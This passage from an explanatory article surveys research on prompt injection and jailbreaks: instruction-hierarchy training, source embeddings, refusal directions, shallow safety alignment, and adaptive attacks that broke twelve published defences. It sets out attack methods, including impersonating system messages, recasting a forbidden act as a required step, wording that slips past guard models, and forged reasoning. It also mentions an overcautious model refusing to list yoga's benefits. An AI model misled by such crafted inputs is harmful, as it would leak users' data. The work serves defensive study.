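4. The script marks each reply as a pass or a fail, and an update to the parameters makes the passing replies more likely and the failing ones less likely.

The attacking model itself never changes, but the attacks get harder anyway, because it always tests them on the latest version of its target.

Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5 Mini. Higher is better on every line of this selection from their results.

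| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust (attacks from an online game), developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (includes prompt injection) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
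| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Most of the tests used tasks unlike the training tasks, and many used tasks that a script could not grade. The researchers also hired 127 workers to attack the models, offered them bounties, and let them refine their attacks. The workers broke 36.2% of tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, although they made more attempts per task on the trained one.

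The gains were uneven, though. The model got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, so it had not learned a general ordering that it applied equally to every pair of roles. Its perfect score on the internal test is for a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. People also liked the trained model's ordinary answers a little less. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the falls in win rate and preference score under the heading "No capability regressions", while the paper calls them slight regressions.

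A script that can detect the PIN in a reply is also useful after training, because an application could run it on every reply and block those that contain the PIN, however the model was trained. Training is most valuable for rules that no script can check, such as OpenAI's example of a maths tutor who must help a student without giving away the answer. The trained model scored 0.99 on a test with a tutor, up from 0.97, but a test score doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow the rule.

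Other researchers have extended both parts of this approach. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training pairs from two conflicting text-processing instructions, running a Python program for each to produce the good reply and the bad one. *PISmith* (2026), a paper about an automated attack tool, describes OpenAI's GPT-Red, which trains an attacking model together with a population of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing the original task. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 and reported several times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct injections than with the previous model.

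### Marking the source of every token

All these methods require the model to infer where text came from using role tags, which occupy only a few tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, suspected that this signal fades over a long document, so they marked every token with its source.

Alongside the model's table of vectors for tokens, Wu and colleagues added a small table with one vector for each kind of source: system, user, outside data, and the model's own output. The application knows which source each token came from, and the model adds the two vectors together:

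input vector = vector for the token + vector for its source

Like the rotation in ASIDE, the source vectors mark every token in a way that the sender of an email cannot change. Unlike the rotation, which is fixed, they are learned during training along with the model's other parameters.

On two sets of tests with small Llama models, the average share of attacks resisted rose by up to 15.75 percentage points on one set and 18.68 on the other. The tests also showed how narrow training can be. Wu and colleagues trained some models on planted instructions that resembled the test attacks. With ordinary delimiters, such a model resisted 99.2% of attacks that put the planted text at the end of the data, but only 82.9% when planted text also appeared at the beginning. With source vectors, the rate fell less, from 99.8% to 90.3%. The researchers acknowledged that their method gave only limited protection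 against adaptive attacks.

As with ASIDE, training determines how much weight the model gives to the marker. The marker can also have a different effect than its designers intended. Bolliger and Jäger included source vectors in their five-level model, then tested what each component contributed. The vectors mainly affected how readily the model refused, and had less effect on whether it followed the right instruction when instructions conflicted.

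Ye and colleagues based their finding that style outweighs labels on measurements inside the model. They placed identical web text under each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal vectors. Because the text didn't vary, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied it to real conversations in four open models, text written in a user's style but placed under a tool label still registered as 76% to 88% user text and never more than 20% tool text. These models used ordinary role tags, so the result doesn't show how source vectors would perform in the same test.

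### Authority that models learned elsewhere

A model learns about authority before anyone trains it on role labels, because the text it first learns from is full of bosses, experts and majorities. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly these cues and role labels affect which instruction a model follows. The study gave six models 100 writing tasks with pairs of conflicting formatting instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. In one version, the system message contained the instruction that should take priority, and the user's message contained the other. In another version, the user's message contained both, but attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, or said that 90% of experts supported one of them.

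Among replies that satisfied exactly one of the two instructions, GPT-4o mini followed the system message 47.5% of the time. It followed the CEO 70.0% of the time and the expert majority 77.8% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the system message 23.6% of the time and the majority 62.0% of the time.

The models date from 2024, and GPT-5 Mini's scores on conflicts between system and user suggest that newer ones handle the labels far better, though the tests differ. Geng and colleagues also measured the two kinds of cue separately and never set a CEO's instruction in the user's message against the system message, so the study doesn't show which one the models would follow. The study does provide some evidence that training helps. The two GPT models, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, followed the system message more often than the other four. In the few cases where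 they pointed out the conflict, they almost never then followed the lower-ranked instruction.

Role labels can also pick up meanings that their designers did not intend. Tool output ranks lowest, so a developer might hope to make a model more suspicious of a text by presenting it as the output of a mock tool call. A small experiment tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that graded other models' answers. An attacking model had seven rounds to devise a text that would earn a good mark without a proper answer. When the graders marked school maths as right or wrong, the mock tool call usually made the attacks more successful. On two other grading tasks, it did not reliably help any of the graders.

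One possible reason is that tool results in training are usually true, since a search engine or calculator tends to be more reliable on facts than the user. A model could learn to believe tool output even as it learns not to obey it, and a false statement alone can fool a grader. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason, the attacks worked less often and the mock tool call no longer increased their success rate, though 27% of attacks on the wrapped version still succeeded.

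### More attacks, or more kinds of attack

Training on more attacks, an obvious remedy if training covers too few inputs, can make agents easier to hijack. Zorz reported this result in November 2026, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, from research by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *PIPETTE*.

Researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The most successful of these attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

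The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings the researchers tried, but the gap was large only in this one, at 19 tasks against 11. In the other three settings, which used a different model or a different training method, the copies differed by one or two tasks out of 40. The comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training made either worse. Zorz also points out that the researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model.

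He and his colleagues suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words. An attack tool is rewarded for any success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is finished, the reward does little to push it toward others. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capital letters. To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to sort the attacks by strategy and rate how well the strategies found so far accounted for a set of attacks from another source. For both tools, the rating stopped improving early in the run.

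Their own tool gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy not yet in the collection. After training on these attacks, the agents almost never followed ready-made injections. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times per task still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%, whereas conventional training on the other two collections had made it less useful. The variety of attacks may not explain all of these results, because He and colleagues also changed how the agent trains, teaching it to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request.

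## How a crafted input shifts the outcome

Training makes the email assistant tend to follow its rule against forwarding messages to strangers. An attacker's email could overcome this tendency in four ways.

### Four kinds of shift

The email can outweigh the rule. Suppose a stranger writes that a family will lose its flat unless someone sends a copy of the lease by noon. The model identifies the sender as a stranger and the lease as something the rule forbids sending, but the plea to send it influences the model more strongly than the rule does.

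Impersonation misleads the model about who is speaking. Part of the email is written as if the user were asking for the lease to go to a new letting agent. The model still ranks the user above strangers, but it mistakes the stranger's words for the user's.

An attacker can redefine the user's task so that the forbidden act looks like part of it. For example, an email might define a summary of the thread as a short message to the sender with the original documents attached, including a lease. The email contains no request to forward anything, but when the user asks for a summary, the assistant sends the lease as part of producing one.

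Finally, training had little effect on how the model responds to unfamiliar text. The email might write its request as a knitting pattern in a rarely written language. The developer's examples made forwarding unlikely after ordinary requests, but hardly changed its probability after text like this.

All four emails make the assistant more likely to forward the lease, but strictly speaking, only outweighing changes its preference. In that case, the model has the right description of the situation and still favours the forbidden act. Impersonation and redefinition leave the preference unchanged but give the model a wrong description of the situation. For unfamiliar text, training never established much of a preference. The lease leaks in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, making the model more reluctant to obey strangers doesn't help if it mistakes a stranger for the user.

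Some attacks fit more than one category. In the pirate-joke test from pnote.eu, the planted text began with "I changed my mind". That looks like impersonation, since only the user can change their mind about the user's task. But when Przemek asked the model to separate the instruction from the data, it could. This suggests that it had correctly identified the planted text as data and that the joke request outweighed the request to correct grammar. However, he asked in a separate prompt, and a model that can work out who is speaking when asked may not do so while correcting grammar. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to examine the model's internal activity during the original task.

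Ye and colleagues wrapped one fixed command, to upload a secret file, in 212 framings, some of which attributed the text to the user. They hid these in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and measured how strongly the command registered inside the model as user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this measure was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The pattern held even among framings that all attributed the text to the user. This is a correlation, however, and a framing that sounds more like a user may also be more persuasive.

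Another of their experiments better distinguishes the two explanations. The researchers planted text that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning and gave a reason to comply with a harmful request. Absurd reasons worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If the argument itself had outweighed the rule, its quality should have mattered more than its style, so the attack worked mostly by impersonating the model's reasoning. The experiment used OpenAI's 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

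The pirate joke may well have worked in both ways at once. The four kinds classify mechanisms, and a single email can use several.

### The margin

The margin, or log-odds in favour of keeping the rule, determines how likely a breach is. If the assistant has only two options, refusing to forward the lease or forwarding it, a margin of m gives

P(forwards the lease) = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

Suppose a plain request from a stranger gives a margin of 6.9. The odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of refusing, or about a 0.1% chance of compliance. If the attacker adds thirty tokens to the email and each one lowers the margin by 0.3, together they lower it by 9.0, to −2.1.

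| Tokens added | Margin | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 29% |
| 30 | −2.1 | 89% |

Each token multiplies the odds that the model forwards the lease by only about 1.35. But the first ten tokens raise the probability by less than two percentage points, while the last ten raise it by sixty. Someone who only watched whether the model forwarded the lease would see almost no change after the first ten tokens, even though the attack was already a third complete.

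The same arithmetic shows why a very low failure rate on ordinary emails can be misleading. If further training doubled the margin to 13.8, the plain request would succeed about once in a million tries instead of once in a thousand. But the attacker would need only twice as many of these tokens to reach even odds, 46 instead of 23.

This additive picture is too simple because real tokens don't have fixed effects. A second plea probably adds less than the first, and if each token had 5% less effect than the one before, they could never reduce the margin by more than 6.0 in total. The margin would stay above 0.9, and the chance of compliance below 29%. Tokens can also depend on each other, so that half a sentence has no effect without the other half. With impersonation, one phrase might change how the model identifies the speaker and so change the margin a lot at once. The arithmetic shows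 how small effects can add up, but whether they do in a particular model has to be measured.

The margin is also difficult to measure, because a model can word a refusal or a compliant reply in many ways. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes one that compares the probability that a reply opens with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", with the probability that it opens with anything else. This is easy to compute, but it counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

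### Where refusal sits inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token the model processes. Researchers call the space of these vectors activation space. A direction in this space can correspond to a concept. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also found early evidence that a known type of jailbreak, which adds strings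 of odd tokens to a request, works by weakening this direction.

The sender of an email cannot alter a model's activations, because that requires access to the model's internals. The result still matters for crafted inputs because it suggests that a model's many different refusals depend on something close to a single quantity, which text can also change.

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reported cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which every sampled direction could do so. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of refusal in three models, including refusals of requests that were harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The categories had clearly different directions, with a typical cosine similarity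 of 0.4 to 0.6 in one model (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal.

Suppressing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

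*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar split. It tests how many directions it takes to both cause and suppress a behaviour reliably. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both of the small models tested, and several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals that come from an instruction, such as an order to decline every request, even five were not enough.

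These results are compatible with the 2024 finding if it means that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but they count against the stronger idea that refusal is located in one place. They also suggest caution about the email assistant. Its ban on forwarding comes from the firm's instructions, so it may have more in common with the refusals that Wang and colleagues couldn't capture, though neither study tested such a rule.

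### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction led it to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request.

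Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the distinction between a model's harm signal and its refusal signal to compare three families of jailbreak, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Attacks that gave the model a persona to play weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Attacks that reworded the request did the opposite. Attacks that disguised the request as computer code weakened both signals, so the model represented the prompt much as it would a harmless one.

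These patterns resemble three of the four kinds of shift. The persona attacks look like outweighing, since the model detected the harm and complied anyway. Rewording looks like redefinition, and the disguise as code looks like unfamiliar text. The match is loose because reworded requests succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so that signal alone cannot determine the outcome.

The harm signal returned once the model began to answer, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and moderately for the code attack, but by then the model was already committed to complying. Chua and colleagues trained the harm and refusal signals to rise together. Their method penalises the model whenever either signal falls below a set level on harmful requests or rises above zero on harmless ones, and it applies the same rule while the model is answering. Across four attacks, this cut the average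 success rate by a factor of 4.67 for Llama and 4.75 for Qwen without making needless refusals more common. Training is thus partly responsible for the gap between recognising harm and refusing, and better training can narrow it.

Other studies suggest that the harm signal only partly explains why jailbreaks work. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the signal in most of the models tested, but much less in one. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that restoring the signal in two models under attack brought back refusals more often than a random change of the same size did, by 34 percentage points in one model and 17 in the other. Replacing a model's entire internal state restored refusal every time, even when the replacement came from a harmless request, so this effect came from disrupting the attack in general and did not depend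 on information about harm.

### The first few words of a reply

Another finding from 2024 concerns where in a reply safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models from which their developers had trained them. For each position k in a harmful answer, they calculated how far the two models disagreed about the next token:

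D(k) = Σ_v P_chat(v) · log [ P_chat(v) / P_base(v) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models is zero when they assign the same probabilities. Between the models with and without safety training, it was large over the first few tokens of a reply and small after that, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

The first words of a reply strongly affect whether a language model goes on to produce harmful content. The base model of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. Starting its reply with an apology and the words "but I cannot" reduced that figure to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. When the reply instead began as a harmful answer, chat models that had almost never produced harmful content did so more than half the time.

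This helps explain why repeated sampling alone can draw harmful replies from Llama 2. Each new sample is another chance to get a reply that doesn't start with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training does not push its effect beyond the first few words of a reply. People who write training examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the later part of a harmful answer, so it is never penalized there. When they added training examples in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal, the effect extended further into the reply and several common attacks worked less well.

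*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why nearly all the learning in safety training happens at the start of a reply. If a model assigns probability p to the next token of a training example, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Before safety training, "I" might have a probability of 0.01 as the first word after a harmful request, so 1 − p is 0.99. Once the reply has reached "I cannot help with", the base model may already give the right next word a probability of 0.95, so 1 − p is only 0.05.

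Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of each token rose sharply after the first few but levelled off at around 0.5. So the proof describes an idealised case, and real models show a weaker version of the same effect. The researchers also argue that deeper refusals won't solve the whole problem, since a short harmful passage in the middle of a long refusal could still turn the model toward a harmful answer.

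Someone who emails the assistant cannot write any part of its reply, but the email can make some openings more likely than others. The forbidden act may also come late in the output, as a tool call after a long, ordinary summary. If the training behind the rule is also shallow, it would have little effect that late in the output, although these studies covered harmful answers, not tool calls.

Shallowness describes the probabilities of words, but a model's internal vectors can still show that an answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reported that the signs of harm inside a model grew clearer as a harmful answer went on, though the model wasn't using them to stop. The signs were easiest to read when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through the answer.

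Safety training can affect more than the start of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the request before it decides whether to answer. The effect of training then spread across the whole assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that models trained to reason about safety diverged greatly from the base model throughout their responses to safety-related requests, but changed little on general ones. A large divergence shows that training changed the model's behaviour deep into the response, but a separate test is needed to show whether the new behaviour withstands an attacker.

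### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, May 2026) proposes a more general account of how an input can move a model from refusing to answering. A model turns each token into a vector, so the whole input is a point in a space with many dimensions. A small step away from that point can change both how harmful the model perceives the request to be and the margin. If refusal depended only on perceived harm, any step that left perceived harm unchanged would also leave the margin unchanged.

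A refusal-escape direction changes the margin without changing the perceived harm, at least for very small steps. One can find it by taking the direction in which the margin changes fastest and subtracting the part that also affects the perceived harm. The remainder is an escape direction, and if nothing remains, none exists at that point.

A made-up formula for the email assistant illustrates this. Let u measure how strongly the model registers the recipient as a stranger, let w measure how much the email looks like routine office mail, and suppose that

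margin = 7u − 2w

With u at 1 and w at 0, the margin is 7 and the assistant almost certainly refuses. If an attacker raises w to 4, the margin falls to −1 and the chance of forwarding rises to 73%. The model still represents the recipient as a stranger just as strongly, but a factor that should have been irrelevant now outweighs that.

Chen, Liu and Cao trace escape directions to two kinds of source. Some arise where one layer passes the model's estimate of harm to the next, because other features of the input alter how much that estimate counts. The rest arise at the end of the computation from what they call a side-channel, the part of the choice between answering and refusing that doesn't depend on the estimate of harm. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a model cannot lose all its escape directions and keep its intended behaviour on harmless requests.

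They looked for these directions in five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using five known attacks and 100 pairs of prompts for each combination of model and attack. Each pair had a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They moved gradually through the vector space from the first to the second. Many of the models began to comply in the first half of the path, often within the first 5%. Escape directions accounted for nearly all of the change in the margin along the path, and the side-channel contributed most consistently.

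Adding meaningless blank positions to a harmful request was enough to expose an escape direction. Each extra position gives the attacker more dimensions to move in, which may be one reason so many jailbreaks add text to a request instead of just rewording it.

The experiments depend heavily on how the researchers defined perceived harm. They assumed that everything affecting the margin for the original request was part of perceived harm. The escape direction was therefore zero at the start by definition, and its appearance after padding is partly a result of that definition. The path between two prompts also passes through points that don't correspond to any real text, so an attacker could not follow it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether suppressing these directions makes jailbreaks fail. For now, the account describes precisely how a model could represent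 a request as harmful and still be led to answer it, with some evidence that this happens in small models.

### Whether reasoning widens the margin

Most of these findings come from models that answer immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which gives them a chance to recall the rule, check who is asking and notice anything odd. This might widen the margin enough that small pushes from a crafted input no longer change the outcome.

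*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives good evidence that attacks on early reasoning models work less often the more the models reason. In one task, o1-preview and o1-mini had to solve sums while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker could fill. In another, the models had to answer questions from web pages with planted instructions. In many cases, the attacks' success rate approached zero as reasoning increased, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Unlike many defences, extra reasoning also made the models better at ordinary work.

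More reasoning did not always stop attacks. In some settings, attacks at first became more successful as the model reasoned more, perhaps because a model also needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions. On requests for harmful information, attackers could often find a wording that did not clearly violate the policy, and more reasoning did not reduce their success rate to zero.

Zaremba and colleagues listed four conditions for a model to behave safely under attack. The model must (1) be able to separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data, (2) have a clear policy to follow, (3) know that policy, and (4) be able to apply it to unusual cases. Their results show that reasoning helps with the fourth. An email that impersonates the user defeats the first, and a model can reason flawlessly from the mistaken belief that the user wrote it.

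Reasoning also helps less on unfamiliar inputs. When the attacker altered images instead of text, the largest amount of reasoning OpenAI tried lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, proposed that extra computation helps only if the model's training covered something like the attacked input. Otherwise, the model can't follow its instructions on that input, however long it reasons.

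The researchers tested this on three image-reading models with different amounts of training against attacks. They scored each model by how improbable the attacker's target text remained during an attack, so a higher score meant a safer model. Telling the most heavily trained model to ignore any text in the image raised its score after 100 attack steps from 13.5 to 21.2. The same warning lowered the score of the model with no such training from 6.4 to 2.9. In a separate test on a reasoning model, extra thinking helped little until the researchers had trained the part that processes images to resist attacks. If text works the same way, reasoning widens the margin most in models where training has already made it wide.

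A model's reasoning gives attackers a new target. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that planting an unrelated puzzle in a prompt could cut a model's accuracy on its real task by up to 60%. Some models followed the planted text in their reasoning but showed no sign of it in their answers. Further training restored much of the lost accuracy, raising one small model's score on a mathematics test under this attack from 4.9% to 57.8%. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts inserted into their reasoning. An outsider normally can't insert anything there, but Ye and colleagues produced much the same effect by planting forged reasoning in ordinary messages.

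*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) confirmed that small open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer. But longer reasoning makes a model less secure if an attacker can see the intermediate steps, or if those steps can themselves cause harm, because there is more text in which something can go wrong.

A model that reasons no longer has a single margin for each email. It writes some chain of reasoning r, and the margin then depends on r as well as on the email x. The overall chance of a breach is an average over all the chains the model might write:

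P(breach | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(breach | x, r)

Suppose that in 99% of its chains, the assistant notes that the recipient is a stranger and then forwards the lease once in 10,000 times. In the other 1%, it misses this and forwards the lease half the time. The overall risk is about 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from that 1%. An attacker can raise the risk by finding an email that makes the assistant miss this more often. If it now does so in 60% of chains, the risk is 30%, even though it still forwards the lease only once in 10,000 times when it notices that the recipient is a stranger.

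## Why an attacker who can search has the advantage

An attacker doesn't need to know in advance which kind of shift will work on the email assistant. They can send an email, see what the assistant does, change the wording and send another. The rule against forwarding therefore has to hold against an attacker who searches in this way, but most published tests of defences have used weaker attackers.

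### Tests with a fixed list of attacks

Researchers usually test a new defence by trying a list of attacks that worked on earlier models and reporting the share that succeed. This share is an average over the list, but security depends on the worst email an attacker could send, and the list may contain nothing close to it.

The test also favours the defender because the list of attacks is public before the defence exists. Developers can train on those attacks, or on similar ones, and keep adjusting the defence until the score looks good. A real attacker, however, writes a malicious email after the developers have finished.

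Security engineers judge a system by how it holds up against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack to suit the defence. They usually assume this attacker knows the whole design. The assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. This assumption suits language models because anyone can rent the model behind a firm's email assistant, and researchers publish many of the defences.

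### A decade of broken image defences

The field first learned this from image classifiers. In 2013 and 2014, researchers reported that changes too small to notice could make a classifier mislabel a photograph. Such changes were easy to find because a classifier's output varies smoothly with the brightness of each pixel. A program can therefore calculate which way to adjust every pixel to favour the wrong label, take a small step in that direction and repeat.

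Many defences followed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers regularly broke even those published at top conferences, using variants of simple, well-known attacks. The defences had looked strong because their designers tested them with attacks that weren't tailored to them. Some defences, for instance, only made one way of calculating the nudges unreliable, so an attacker could still find harmful images by calculating the nudges another way.

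One approach did make the classifier meaningfully more robust. At each training step, a program searched for the changes that would most mislead the current version of the classifier, and the classifier then trained on them. But this protected it only against the kind of change the program searched for.

In the standard version of the image problem, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have not solved even this version. With language models the attacker usually has no such limit, and it is often unclear what counts as a success, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. The paper also reports a more hopeful view, that a chatbot's task might be simpler because it only needs to avoid certain behaviour in all contexts,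 while a classifier has to be able to give every label in the right context. That may be true of instructions for building a weapon, but it is less encouraging for the email assistant, which should forward the lease to some people and not to others.

Attackers also found text harder to work with than images at first, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel. One well-known method takes 500 steps, each with 512 queries to the model, to tune a string of 20 tokens, and people often wrote better attacks by hand. Without a strong automatic attack that needed little compute, researchers went back to testing defences with fixed lists or with generic attacks on limited compute, and many defences again looked strong. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks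 to eight defences against prompt injection and got past all of them, with success rates above 50%.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attacker

The broadest test of this kind came in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve published defences and later presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They didn't invent a new attack. All their attacks follow the same loop:

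1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score them by sending them to the defended system and judging how close each came to success.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of writing candidates, and start again.

They ran this loop in four ways. One of these, the gradient attack, calculates which token swaps should help, much as the image attacks did. They found it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.

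In each session of the reinforcement learning attack, a model writes a text over five rounds, seeing the defended system's reply and a score after each attempt. It runs 32 separate sessions per target. Training then makes the model more likely to write the way it did in its best sessions.

The search attack works like selective breeding. A model receives a sample of earlier attempts with their results and writes new variants, up to a limit of 800 queries. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10. Without these ratings, near misses would be indistinguishable from hopeless attempts, and the search would be random guessing.

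The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text.

Here are the main results. Where a defence faced several automated attacks or ran on several models, the table gives a headline figure.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
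| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 95% or more |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains against prompt injection | Every case tested |
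| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Trains against prompt injection | 96% |
| Guard model | Protect AI | Flags suspicious input | 90% |
| Guard model | PromptGuard | Flags suspicious input | 94% |
| Guard model | Model Armor | Flags suspicious input | 90% |
| Guard model | PIGuard | Flags suspicious input | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Every case tested |
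| Secret check | MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the hardened model based on Llama 3.3 70B. The defences were the same in both kinds of test.

Many successful attacks avoided what the defence was designed to stop. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to keep the model focused on it. Attackers presented the forbidden act as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user asked, so the reminder gave the agent no reason to skip it. Against defences based on training, the reinforcement learning attack mostly impersonated a system message. The same two mechanisms, redefinition and impersonation, could shift the email assistant.

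Attacks on the defence MELON succeed more often when the attacker knows its design. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same action turns up in both runs, it probably came from planted text, so MELON flags it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON's design. When the researchers described MELON to the attacking model, it soon wrote texts whose instructions applied only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret had therefore stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

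Four of the defences used guard models, separate learned models that inspect inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. The search attack received the guard's verdict and confidence score, so it could look for wording that got past both the guard and the agent. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notices, and a guard strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. Two of the guards, Protect AI and PIGuard, already disrupted ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks on its own but only 39% with either guard. Nasr and colleagues still recommend guards as an inexpensive way to stop careless attackers.

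People were the most successful attackers. In 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the search attack, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people with different ideas.

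In the Prompt Sandwiching challenge, only 0.2% to 0.3% of people's submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked, about the same rate as without the defence. Someone who looked only at this rate would have thought the model nearly secure.

### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. Even so, the search attack often needed few queries. On their main agent benchmark, the median number of queries for a successful search ranged from 13 to 110 across combinations of model and defence. These medians leave out failed searches, so they make the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was.

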